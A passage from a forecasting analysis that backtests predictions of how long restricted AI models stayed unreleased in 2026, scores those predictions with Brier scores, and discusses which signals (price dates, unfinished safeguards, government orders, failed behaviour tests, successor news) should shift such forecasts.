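A fair test of the method takes the models in date order and uses only the waits already known when each model's own wait began. The table uses the 70% weight and Laplace's rule throughout. It leaves out the judgement adjustments because hindsight could easily influence them. No 2026 wait was complete when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so that forecast uses only the nine older models.

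| Model | Start in 2026 | Within 14 days | Within 30 days | Within 90 days | Actual wait in days | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 7 April | 9% | 18% | 27% | 63 | 0.19 |
| GPT-5.6 | 26 June | 26% | 28% | 57% | 13 | 0.42 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 40% | 42% | 64% | 1 | 0.28 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, unadjusted | 30 September | 48% | 51% | 69% | 13 | 0.20 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Late October | 55% | 57% | 72% | 10–20 | 0.16–0.19 |

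Carbon's score is a range because its uncertain start date leaves open whether it met the 14-day deadline.

Forecasts for the four models other than Argon score 0.26 to 0.27 on average, slightly worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. Including Argon brings the average to about 0.25. The method adjusted too slowly as waits became shorter. The GPT-5.6 forecast scored worst because, by June, the only completed 2026 wait was the 63 days for Mythos.

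A forecaster who relied entirely on the 2026 models as soon as there was one would have had an average score of 0.18 to 0.21 across the five. Using all hosted models with no extra weight on 2026 would have given 0.43 to 0.46. The 2026-only rule did well because the short waits continued, so its score doesn't establish that only the newest cases matter. Based on the 2026 set with Carbon included, the next restricted model has an 86% chance of opening within 90 days. If that model stayed closed for longer, the 90-day forecast alone would score 0.73.

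The fifteen forecasts also cover only five separate launches.

### Evidence that should change the forecast most

A published price is most useful when it comes with a date and a named group of buyers. By 13 October, Google had said that Argon's introductory price would end on 30 November. Early coverage, such as Business Today's, mentioned the later price increase without giving a date. If Google had given that date on 30 September, the date would have been strong evidence of a release well before the end of November, because Google would have little reason to offer a discount that expired before customers could use it.

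When a developer names a safeguard it has not finished, the chance of a release in the next few days should fall sharply, while the 90-day chance may hardly change. The forecaster can then track progress on that safeguard, such as Anthropic's filters before Fable 5.

A binding government order should change the forecast much more than a voluntary review. While the US export controls on Fable 5 were in force, the chance of Anthropic reopening it depended almost entirely on when officials would lift them, and little on the company's own readiness. The voluntary process for Argon, by contrast, still allowed a release after 13 days.

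A test failure caused by the model's own behaviour is worse news for release than an unfinished filter. Developers can add a filter to a finished model, but they may have to retrain a badly behaved model or abandon it, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. After such a failure, the forecaster should lower the probability of release for every deadline, including the distant ones.

News of a successor makes the restricted model less likely to be released under its own name, because the developer may skip straight to the newer one, as Google did when it dropped Gemini 3.5 Pro and went on to Argon. But the same news can make it more likely that the public will soon get a model at least as capable.
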